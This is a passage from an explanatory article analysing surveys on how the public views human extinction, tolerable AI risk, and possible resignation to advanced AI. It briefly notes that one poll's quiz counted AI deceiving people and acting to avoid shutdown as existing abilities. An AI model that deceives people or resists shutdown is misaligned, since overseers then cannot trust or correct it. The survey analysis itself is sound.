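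Study 1 also asked whether the world becomes better when a happy person comes into existence, which is close to the point in dispute. The mean answer was 4.45, just above the midpoint of 4. People who agreed more strongly were more likely to call extinction bad, but the correlation was weak (0.22). How good people expected the future to be was a much stronger predictor (0.51).

The later experiments suggest that forgetting about the future only partly explains why people chose the first step. After a reminder, 50% of Britons and 61% of Americans still chose it, and 23% of Britons and 33% of Americans did so even with a utopia at stake. If forgetfulness were the whole explanation, the reminder should have changed most people's answers. Some who still chose the first step may have skimmed the text, but others may well hold something like the person-affecting view.

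A strict version of that view can't explain the utopia result, though. Describing a wonderful future raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by 53 percentage points in Britain and 48 in the United States, and most of that future would belong to people who aren't born yet. Many people evidently do give weight to the distant future when someone describes it and assures them it will be good. Coleman and colleagues found something similar when they gave Americans a list of reasons why extinction might be bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Because the list prompted people with these reasons, the result doesn't show which ones they would think of on their own.

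Participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues take this as a hint that more thought leads people towards Parfit's view. The evidence is weak because people who enjoy such puzzles may be more comfortable with abstract questions, and the effect was small in the American sample. In the blog post, Schubert concluded only that lay judgements about extinction may be relatively unstable, partly because most people have not thought much about it.

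These judgements could affect how people compare AI with nuclear war. Suppose someone puts the chance of a nuclear war that kills 80% of humanity at 10%, and the chance that AI kills everyone at 5%. If she counts only deaths, the war is the bigger threat, because its expected loss is 8% of humanity, compared with 5% for AI. But she could easily rank AI as the bigger threat if she finds extinction uniquely bad. The Oxford experiments didn't specify the cause of the catastrophe, so they can't show whether people reason this way.

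### Asking about acceptance and replacement

Few surveys include a direct question about whether human extinction would be acceptable. Coleman and colleagues' question comes closest, but answering "neither good nor bad" does not necessarily mean that a person would accept extinction. YouGov's published results from the 2022 poll show when Americans think humans will die out (21% answered "never"), but not whether they would mind.

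In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated how negative or positive they found things that AI might do within ten years. "Destroys humanity" scored −43.4%, about the same as "leads to personal loneliness" (−43.5%) and less negative than misuse by criminals (−66.1%). How likely each outcome seemed probably affected how negative it felt, since respondents expected criminal misuse and on average did not expect AI to destroy humanity. Many may also have thought about each item only briefly.

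Surveys about the end of the world raise a different problem, because some believers expect something better to follow it. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes surveys of more than 3,400 Americans and Canadians that measured, among other things, whether people think the end will ultimately be good or bad. The lead researcher, Matthew Billet, told DW that people who expect a utopia afterwards, and expect to help bring it about, can tolerate threats that distress others. The end they expect may not be extinction, so welcoming it is different from accepting the death of every human with nothing to follow.

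Better evidence may come from *The End of the World*, an Oregon Research Institute project that runs from May 2025 to April 2028 and plans nationally representative surveys on extinction and other global catastrophes. One of its starting points is that some people may be indifferent to extinction or even favour it.

Replacement by AI is a separate question, because some people might regard the surviving AI as humanity's successor. Landymore writes in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that some people in the AI industry would accept this outcome. There appears to be no published poll on whether many members of the public agree. The Oxford studies didn't test this, because their description of extinction mentioned no successor.

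Questions about whether human extinction would be bad are hard to word, as a questionnaire for philosophers shows. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* invited readers to take the questionnaire, which also covered replacement by a new species of humans. One statement was that a world without humanity would, all things considered, be good. A reader objected that this could mean either that such a world would be better than nothing or that it would be better than a world with people in it. A poll on replacement by AI would have the same problem, and respondents would also need to know whether the machines kill the people alive at the time or take over as humans gradually have fewer children, and whether the machines are conscious. Someone who holds the person-affecting view might accept the gradual version and be horrified by the violent one, although both end with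 no humans left.

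## How much extinction risk people accept

People who think extinction would be terrible may still tolerate some chance of it, just as drivers tolerate some chance of a fatal crash. Two sets of results published in 2026 seem to differ greatly on how large a chance people will tolerate. In the first, Americans typically said that extinction would have to be about 30% likely this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. In the second, 94% of Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. If both answers were acceptable chances of extinction, they would differ by a factor of about 160,000.

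### When prevention should come first

The 30% figure comes from Coleman and colleagues, who ran five studies with 2,147 people between July 2022 and March 2024. In the first two, one American and one Chinese, participants estimated the percentage chance of human extinction and said how high it would have to be before extinction should become "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". In another survey, Americans ranked extinction against other issues. In the last two studies, both experiments, the researchers tried to change people's answers.

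| Group | Date | Median estimate of the chance | Median chance needed for top priority | Share needing a higher chance than they expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US survey, 185 people | July 2022 | 5% | 30% | 71% |
| Chinese survey, 143 people | February 2023 | 15% | 40% | 64% |
| US ranking survey, 251 people | March 2024 | 5% | – | – |
| City experiment, control group | January 2023 | – | 20% | 75% |
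| City experiment, city question first | January 2023 | – | 9.5% | 63% |
| Training experiment, control group | March 2023 | 12% | 22% | 61% |
| Training experiment, trained group | March 2023 | 5% | 20% | 77% |

(The experiments had 1,000 and 568 American participants. A dash marks a figure that the article does not give.)

In each of the three surveys, about three-quarters of people put the chance of extinction at 1% or more. The American median is close to forecasters' estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, updated 2026) reports that users of the prediction website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

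The researchers had expected lower estimates in China, because people in collectivist societies may worry less about technology and tend to be more hopeful about the future. The Chinese median was three times the American median, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the means were similar (22.5% and 20.1%). The samples also differed in quality, with 59 of the 202 people recruited in China failing an attention check, compared with 13 of 198 in the United States. The result is therefore weak evidence that the two countries differ. Most people in both countries thought extinction was not likely enough to be the top priority.

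A threshold of 30% doesn't mean that people accept a risk of 29%. The same Americans thought the world was spending 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and should spend 11% (both medians), which is roughly the share it spends on health care. People who want to spend that much don't regard a 5% chance of extinction as acceptable, even if they would give another problem higher priority.

People could also sound much more alarmed when the question was different. In the 2022 survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risks of extinction should be the very highest priority, but 71% gave a threshold above their own estimate, so at least 34% did both. Acquiescence bias could explain some of this, since one question only required people to agree, while the other required a number. Participants in the Oxford study by Schubert and colleagues also leaned towards rating work on extinction risk as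 more important to fund than areas such as education and health care, with a mean of 5.43 on a scale from 1 to 7.

In the ranking survey, by contrast, extinction came sixth of eight issues, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transportation and car crashes. The standard deviation of its rank, which measures how spread out the answers are, was 2.73. Random ranking would have given about 2.3, so many people must have put extinction near the top of the list and many others near the bottom.

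Resignation explains little of this, since 92% of respondents told Coleman and colleagues that humanity could do something to reduce the risks at least slightly. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated governments' ability to reduce the risks meaningfully at a mean of 5.78, companies' at 4.87 and typical citizens' at 3.04. But someone who believes governments could reduce the risk may still doubt that more money would reduce it by much. That is a good reason to put health care first, because a budget should depend on how much harm the next dollar prevents.

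The researchers also suggest that people may care more about relieving present suffering than about protecting humanity's future. The percentage format may also have raised the thresholds, as it seems to raise estimates of likelihood.

### Two attempts to change people's priorities

Coleman and colleagues tested whether a comparison with a smaller disaster would lower the threshold. Half of the 1,000 participants in the city experiment first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. They said how likely it would have to be before reducing it became the very highest priority, then answered the same question about a risk to everyone in the world. The other half answered only the question about the world.

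The comparison should matter a great deal to anyone who multiplies probability by deaths. If a participant's threshold for the city of one million is 50%, the expected loss is 500,000 lives. For eight billion people, a 1 in 16,000 chance of extinction gives the same expected loss. The median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%, which is still about 1,500 times that chance.

Participants then chose how to divide limited resources between extinction risks and five current issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The city question, which had halved the threshold, had no detectable effect on these choices. The average was 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 in the group asked the city question, a difference small enough to be chance.

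In the other experiment, researchers trained one group for 10 to 15 minutes to calculate expected value, which means multiplying how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. The group practised on examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands, and 85% answered at least two of three practice questions correctly. The researchers then told the group to apply the method to extinction.

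The training did not change participants' thresholds or priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. As a result, more of them believed extinction was too unlikely to be the top priority. Perhaps practice with numbers made people more cautious about giving large ones.

Coleman and colleagues conclude that these priorities appear relatively fixed and that people may not derive them from their beliefs about likelihood. The second conclusion has more support than the first. On the same seven-point scale, the control group in the city experiment leaned slightly towards preventing extinction (0.54), while the control group in the training experiment leaned the other way (−0.68). The researchers don't discuss this gap, which is much larger than any effect of their interventions. One possible reason is that participants in the city experiment had just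 read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened. If so, reading a vivid scenario can shift people's priorities, although the lesson in arithmetic did not.

### The Australian aviation standard

In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reported that 94% of respondents to the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, which surveyed 933 Australians, expect AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. He wrote that expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than that standard, and that AI experts put it 30,000 times higher.

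Noetel's article does not give the wording of the aviation question or the calculation behind the two multiples. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) cites a technical report compiled in November 2025 but gives only the same headline figures. It is unclear whether respondents knew how safe flying is when they answered, or which other standards they could have chosen.

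Noetel puts the risk of dying on a flight at 1 in 30 million and aviation deaths at about 150 a year. These figures are consistent if passengers take about 4.5 billion flights a year, which is roughly right.

Multiplying 150 by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, and multiplying it by 30,000 gives 4.5 million. Noetel's article opens with an image of five Dreamliners crashing every day, which matches the lower multiple because 600,000 deaths a year is about 330 people per plane.

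The probabilities behind the multiples are harder to trace. Noetel cites expert forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 between 2% and 12%. If every catastrophe killed all eight billion people, even a 2% risk would mean about 2.1 million expected deaths a year over 75 years, or 14,000 times as many as aviation causes. The multiple of 4,000 must therefore be based on the assumption that most catastrophes leave survivors.

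His range matches the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Combining the tournament's estimates for extinction from AI with the assumption that every other AI catastrophe killed exactly 10% of people gives these expected deaths by 2100:

- Superforecasters: 0.38% × 8 billion + 1.62% × 0.8 billion ≈ 43 million
- AI experts: 3% × 8 billion + 9% × 0.8 billion = 312 million

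Over 75 years, that comes to about 580,000 and 4.2 million deaths a year, or 3,900 and 28,000 times aviation's 150. Rounded to one digit, these multiples match Noetel's two figures, so his figures are at least plausible given the forecasts. He may have calculated them differently, because other assumptions also fit. For example, a catastrophe that always killed about 30% of humanity would give nearly the same multiples.

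### From a chance per century to deaths per year

The same method can convert the American answers into expected deaths. If the risk is the same every year, a 5% chance of extinction over a century is about 0.05% a year. For a population of eight billion, that is about 4 million expected deaths a year, some 27,000 times as many as aviation causes.

| Chance of extinction in a century | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Compared with aviation |
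| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.36% | 28 million | 190,000 times |
| 5% | 0.05% | 4 million | 27,000 times |
| 1% | 0.01% | 800,000 | 5,400 times |
| About 1 in 530,000 | 1 in 53 million | 150 | The same |

The typical American estimate thus gives almost the same multiple as AI experts' estimates. But the Americans were estimating the risk of extinction from any cause, including nuclear war, while Noetel's figure covers only AI and includes catastrophes with survivors. If AI accounted for 2 of the 5 percentage points in the American estimate, the multiple would be about 11,000.

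The calculation assumes a constant population of eight billion and a constant yearly risk. The second assumption is doubtful for AI, because the danger in 2026 may be very different from the danger in 2060. So when Noetel writes that Australians "currently face" the equivalent of five crashes a day, he is spreading a forecast for the whole century evenly over its days.

A more basic assumption is that a 1-in-2,000 chance of eight billion deaths is as bad as the certain death of 4 million people. Someone who finds extinction uniquely bad will think the 1-in-2,000 chance is worse. Others doubt that small risks to many people add up this way at all. Philosophers disagree about when they do. Francis argues in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* that preventing a small risk of serious harm to many people should sometimes take precedence.

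Aviation and extinction risks also differ in ways that expected deaths don't measure. Aviation kills some people in most years, and investigators learn from each crash how to prevent others. If the chance of extinction over a century is 5%, there is a 95% chance that it kills nobody, but if it happens, no one survives to learn from it.

### Why both answers can be sincere

A priority threshold depends on how a problem compares with others that compete for the same money and attention, while a safety standard is a requirement that a product must meet regardless of other problems. Someone can consistently demand a high safety standard for something without considering it a top priority. For example, almost everyone expects a lift not to fall, but hardly anyone thinks lift safety should be the government's first concern.

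The two kinds of question also place the burden on different people. If AI has to be as safe as flying, the companies that build it have to meet that standard or wait until they can, whereas if preventing extinction is society's highest priority, the public has to give up some health care or schooling. A respondent can easily demand the safety standard but be reluctant to make that sacrifice.

Much of the risk the Americans were asked about also has nobody who can be held to a standard, because extinction could come from a natural event such as an asteroid impact. Companies choose to build and sell AI, however, and only 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that it is safe.

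Ruth, the invented bus driver, had a standard for acceptable risk close to aviation's but ranked the issue ninth of ten. Her low ranking is most defensible if she thinks a strict law would be enough. A government can require safety tests for AI without making AI its main priority, much as it regulates aircraft.

This defence works only when the safety standard is already met, as it is for lifts. If lifts killed thousands of times more people than anyone was prepared to tolerate, lift safety would soon be near the top of the agenda. Someone who demands aviation-level safety from AI, but believes the actual risk is 5% and sees nobody fixing it, has a strong reason to give the issue higher priority. Coleman and colleagues' experiments suggest that many people never make this connection.

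### Is aviation a fair comparison?

Aviation is a familiar example of a very safe industry, so the question may have led respondents to ask for more safety than they otherwise would. Most were probably saying that AI should be very safe, and few can have had a death rate of 1 in 30 million in mind.

Whether AI meets the public's safety standard depends heavily on what people compare it with. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Noetel's lower figure of 600,000 expected deaths a year would make AI about half as deadly as road traffic, and his higher figure would make it nearly four times as deadly. If respondents had compared AI with cars, the forecasters would have disagreed about whether it met the standard.

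A risk per flight is also not the same as a risk per year, but the gap remains large when both risks are annual. A person who takes 100 flights a year has an annual risk of about 1 in 300,000, and a 5% chance of extinction per century, converted to an annual risk, is about 150 times as great. People also choose each flight and can compare its risk with the benefit of the trip, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect people who never used AI, which is a reason to demand a stricter standard for AI.

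The best reply to these objections is that they are too small to close the gap. Noetel argues that even the lowest expert estimate far exceeds the risk the public will tolerate. The gap is narrower for some well-known sceptics, but it remains. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists the AI scientist Yann LeCun as putting the risk below 0.01%. If the risk were exactly 0.01% over a century, and meant extinction, AI would cause 8,000 expected deaths a year, about 50 times as many as aviation causes.

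The reply is weaker when "catastrophe" covers lesser disasters. The University of Queensland (2026) announced in June that experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next five years, a much higher annual probability than 12% by 2100. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or a collapse of democratic norms could each count. A 10% chance over five years of exactly one million deaths amounts to about 21,000 expected deaths a year. That is 140 times aviation's toll rather than 4,000 times, despite the higher probability.

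According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", a level that normally triggers mandatory measures to reduce the risk. The Australian public seems to agree.

### Accepting risk in exchange for something

The most serious weakness of the aviation question is that it seems to offer safety without any tradeoff, and anyone would prefer a safer product on those terms. Other questions in the Australian survey did include a tradeoff. Noetel reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would even support a 50-year delay.

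These results suggest that people would give something up for safety, although respondents had to imagine for themselves what would be lost in a delay. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might save some of them. If the catastrophe meant extinction, lowering its probability by 4.5 percentage points would save 360 million expected lives. A ten-year delay would lose as many lives only if AI would have prevented 60% of all deaths in those years. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the break-even point would be 6%. Some supporters of delay might change their minds if they saw these numbers, especially if they expect medical breakthroughs soon.

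In a King's College London survey covered in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, two-thirds of British respondents said AI companies should be closely regulated even if that slows development. The question did not include a probability of extinction, and the survey focused largely on jobs, so respondents may have been thinking more about unemployment than extinction.

The Australian survey came closest to measuring how high a probability of catastrophe people would tolerate. Half of respondents would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a future in which AI solves climate change and extends lifespans by 20 years.

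Refusing a 1% risk of extinction is extremely cautious by one simple standard. Suppose someone with 40 years left to live is offered 20 more in exchange for accepting some risk of a catastrophe that would kill her immediately. If she cared only about her own expected years of life, she should accept any risk p below one in three, because (1 − p) × 60 would then be greater than 40. People who refuse a 1% risk must be giving weight to something else. They may care about everyone else who would die, or doubt that the benefits would arrive.

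*The Economics of p(doom)* addresses a similar problem by calculating the highest probability of disaster that a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster economic growth. Any such calculation depends on how much weight the planner gives to future generations and how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already comfortable. Survey respondents also disagree about these things, and a single question can't separate the reasons for their answers.

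The 1% result also shows how much the aviation answer depends on what people are offered in return. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% of them expected AI to be as safe as flying but did not refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe when the reward was large enough. A 1% risk of extinction within a century is more than 5,000 times the aviation level. Some of these people may have been unsure, and "catastrophe" need not mean extinction. Even so, many Australians seem to think AI companies owe them aviation-level safety by default, but seem willing to accept less in return for longer lives and a stable climate.

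## Whether people are resigned to advanced AI

People can want AI to be far safer than it is and still expect companies to build dangerous systems. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, reports the firm's survey of 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. It asked about superhuman AI, meaning systems much better than the best humans at almost every mental task. Of those surveyed, 67% expected somebody to develop it and 23% expected something to prevent it. Yet 64% opposed developing it under current conditions, including 30% who said nobody should ever build it. The rest of that 64% would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. In addition, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

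At least 31% of the sample must have both expected superhuman AI and opposed building it, because 67% and 64% add up to 131%. Bryson Gillette calls this pattern "perceived inevitability", but respondents had only forecast what would happen, not said that it couldn't be prevented. People can expect a preventable outcome because they think those responsible will fail to act, and they may be more angry than resigned. About half of respondents expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards, which may reflect their opinion of companies and politicians more than their view of the technology.

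The 23% is also ambiguous because it combines people who thought the technology would fall short with people who thought the government would step in. Only the second group expressed any faith in prevention.

### Knowledge of AI

The pollsters also tested respondents on 16 things that AI may or may not be able to do already, and sorted them by score.

| Quiz score | Share of adults | Expect superhuman AI | Expect its prevention | Oppose it under current conditions |
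| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 24% | 77% | 15% | 72% |
| Moderate | 61% | 66% | 24% | 64% |
| Low | 15% | 54% | 31% | 49% |

The people who were most certain that superhuman AI was coming were also the most opposed to it. In the high-scoring group, at least 49% must have both expected and opposed it, while in the low-scoring group the share could be as low as 3%. This suggests that expecting the technology did not make people resigned to it, because resignation should have made opposition weakest among the high scorers.

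The quiz may have produced some of this pattern. Its correct answers included AI's ability to deceive people and to act to avoid being shut down, so respondents could score higher because they already feared AI. The pattern changed when people rated their own knowledge. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 59% expected superhuman AI and 36% expected it to be prevented, compared with 70% and 17% of those who claimed a basic understanding.

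### The sponsor and the descriptions

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts support for "fast, unregulated development" at 5%, which counts only respondents who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Adding those who were content to leave superhuman AI to normal business processes raises support for continuing to 16%, still a small minority. The institute, which sponsored the survey, has a position on the subject and in 2023 organised an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

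The descriptions that respondents read are a bigger problem than the sponsor's summary. Before answering, respondents read that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build superhuman AI. They also read that many researchers believed it could follow expert-level AI, which matches skilled professionals, within months or even weeks. The text was balanced about whether the technology was desirable, mentioning both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but anyone who has just read that rich companies intend to build something has good reason to predict that they will.

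Later the same month, 61% of Americans in YouGov's poll for Yahoo thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence. This is very hard to reconcile with 67% expecting superhuman AI, unless many people had no firm expectation and based their answers on the description.

The questionnaire may also have increased opposition, because respondents rated a list of reasons not to develop superhuman AI, probably before giving their overall opinion. On that list, 66% called "potential extinction of humanity" a good reason and 23% called it a bad one. Some of the 23% may have meant only that extinction would be bad.

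Respondents could also support several incompatible policies at once. Among people who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. The 64% support for a pause is therefore a rough measure of how many people would choose a pause over the alternatives.

### The quarter of voters who "don't care"

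In June 2026 Jain reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted by the US magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two, and the headline described them as people who think AI could end humanity "and don't care".

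Overall, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 94% left AI out of their top two issues. If belief in extinction had no connection with priorities, 0.27 × 0.94, or 25.4%, of voters would fall into both groups. The quarter who did so are therefore about as many as chance predicts, and their number alone doesn't show that they are a distinct group of unusually calm people.

About 2% of the sample must have both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue, which is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, 5% to 6% named AI. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true gap could be zero or a few points. Either way, voters who expected AI to kill everyone were hardly more likely to treat it as a top issue. About two-thirds of the voters who named AI did not think extinction likely, so they were presumably worried about jobs or something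 else.

These voters aren't necessarily indifferent. Each could choose only two issues, so choosing AI meant leaving out something like prices or health care. Ruth, who is very worried about extinction from AI but ranks it ninth of ten issues, would count as indifferent on this measure. The published result also has no time limit, so some voters may think extinction is likely only in the distant future. Others may have said "likely" without much conviction.

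A voter may also leave AI off her list of top issues because she sees no way to vote on it. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, says that Americans' views of AI are unusually nonpartisan and that the public is waiting to see what politicians will do. If neither party has a clear position on AI, the issue doesn't help voters choose between candidates.

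People who are resigned to AI would give the same answers, because someone who thinks nobody can stop it has no reason to base her vote on it. The poll can't distinguish resignation from the other explanations. Inaction over nuclear war in the 1980s also had several possible causes.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs offer their own explanation, that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. They note that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. The comparison is reasonable for job losses, which arrive gradually and give voters a chance to react. No one could react after extinction, so the explanation implies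 that concern about it will rise only if some smaller disaster comes first.

Other results suggest that "don't care" poorly describes the public as a whole. On almost the same days as The Argument's poll, YouGov found that 60% of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports a ranking of 39 issues in which AI came only 29th but had gained more importance than any other.

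### What resigned people would say

Almost every poll finds public interest in measures against advanced AI. If most people were resigned to it, they should show little such interest, and they should also doubt that anyone can influence it.

Pollsters have most often asked about the pace of AI. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. YouGov (2026) found 71% on 9–11 May and 65% three weeks later. A January Fox News poll, included in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found 59%.

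| Poll | Date (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, from RealClearPolling | January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 60% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |

The fall in "too fast" answers from 71% to 65% in May probably doesn't mean that people became less concerned. The three answers in the earlier YouGov poll add up to 100%, so respondents seem to have had no "not sure" option. In the later poll, about 12% chose none of the three answers. Among people who did choose one, the share who said "too fast" was slightly higher in the later poll.

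In the first of the two YouGov polls, majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (68%) said AI was moving too fast. Americans aged 65 and over were the most likely to say so (79%), but 64% of adults under 30 agreed.

These majorities are only weak evidence against resignation, however, because people can think AI is developing too fast and also believe that nobody can slow it down. Questions about what governments should do are a better test, especially when respondents have to choose between two policies.

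The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a survey in this format of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its choice of options deserves some suspicion, but respondents' tendency to agree with any statement they are shown could not favour either side.

| Choice for the most advanced AI | First option | Second option | Not sure |
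| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Most people prefer rules to a ban, and a ban to leaving AI companies unregulated. These results help explain why so many supported a pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Many who support a pause probably want some action taken and would accept a weaker measure.

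Support for a pause also depends on how much of the argument respondents hear. In April 2023, YouGov found between 58% and 61% in favour, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities then asked a similar question and estimated support at 51%. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the open letter and included the view of others who disagreed, whereas one YouGov version put the number of signatories above 1,000. YouGov still found 60% support in a version that included a statement of opposition, so the counterargument alone can't account for the drop.

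Most voters want caution on AI even when a pollster mentions competition with China, a common reason for thinking that a slowdown is impossible. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which about eight in ten registered voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage risks, while two in ten favoured moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes widespread support for slowing advanced AI in earlier US surveys, conducted between 2021 and 2023.

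Pessimism about AI doesn't seem to reduce support for regulating it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. Older people show a similar pattern. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Americans aged 55 and over were somewhat more likely than younger ones to expect superhuman AI (70% compared with 64%). Yet in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study covering countries such as Brazil, China, Germany and India, support for regulation rose steadily with age.

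Supporting a policy in a survey requires no sacrifice, so a resigned person might still say yes to express a wish. The polls show that people still want governments to restrain AI, but not whether they believe it would work.

### Whether people think they can influence AI

Most Americans feel they can do little or nothing to control the use of AI in their own lives, according to Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives*. The Verge Today's *Pew research Americans want AI out of their personal lives* gives the share as 57% and adds that 61% want more control. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used* (2026) found a similar wish for more say over AI in health care. People resigned to having little control would have less reason to want more.

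These questions are about encountering AI at the doctor's or at work. A patient may be unable to stop her hospital from using AI to read scans but still think Congress could ban superhuman AI.

Americans also doubt that the government will handle AI well. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), a survey of 2,064 adults in May, found that two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure appropriate use. Fox News found that 36% of voters were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI in 2026, down from 39% in 2023, though the difference could be due to chance.

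This looks like low collective efficacy, but party politics accounts for part of it. Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern. In the CBS poll, most Democrats and independents doubted that policy would ensure AI was used appropriately, while Republicans were divided. A belief that AI is beyond anyone's control should not depend on who is president, so many respondents probably doubt that the current government will regulate AI well, rather than that any government could.

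The evidence from Britain is similar. The polling company Opinium surveyed more than 2,000 adults for the innovation charity Nesta and found that only 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and that many wanted the public to have a greater voice in decisions (Horton 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*). In focus groups for Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, a former teacher from Lancashire said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

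*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It reports that respondents saw AI as something that "happens to them". This is the researchers' summary of a general mood rather than a percentage, so it can't show whether the feeling is stronger in one country than in another.

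People's plans to use AI themselves can also look like resignation. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 48% of the British public would rather avoid AI, yet 43% say they will use it and only 26% say they won't. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll cited by Public Citizen, a US advocacy group, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with it, so at least 42% must have agreed with both.

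In another Ipsos poll, 63% were nervous about AI products and 63% expected to use AI tools more. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* takes this to mean that the public sees AI's expansion as "all but inevitable". But people can expect to use AI tools more without believing that companies can't be stopped from building superhuman AI. An office worker, for example, may learn to use a chatbot because her employer wants her to. Some people are also resisting the tools that already exist. Responsible AI UK (2026) found that some Britons were deliberately limiting their use of AI tools, including young people who were confident that they could use them.

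None of these questions separates what governments could do from what people expect them to do. Pollsters could separate the two by asking whether governments could stop companies from building superhuman AI if they tried, and then whether governments will try. The closest results come from Coleman and colleagues. Nearly all their respondents thought that humanity could do something about extinction risks in general, and that governments could do far more than ordinary citizens. If people think about AI the same way, most are pessimistic about their own influence and their current leaders but still think prevention is possible.

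### A headline that contradicted its poll

In a September 2025 poll of 1,787 readers by the science website Live Science, 76% wanted to stop or delay AI. This included 46% who said humanity must stop developing it now and 30% who wanted to delay it until proper safeguards exist. Another 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and 5% thought AI would never reach the point in question. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* presents the results as outright fatalism, stating in its headline that readers believe it is too late to stop AI, but that seems inconsistent with most readers choosing to stop or delay it.

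The fatalism came from the comments below the poll, where one reader thanked God that she was old and would not live to see the catastrophe. The commenters were a small, self-selected subset of readers who had themselves chosen to vote. They had also just read an alarming introduction, in which Afifi-Sabet (*Do you think we should stop the progress of AI*) asked whether to stop AI before it could "snuff us out at the snap of its fingers". The 46% therefore can't be generalised to the public, however many people voted.

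### Why extinction is a weak campaign message

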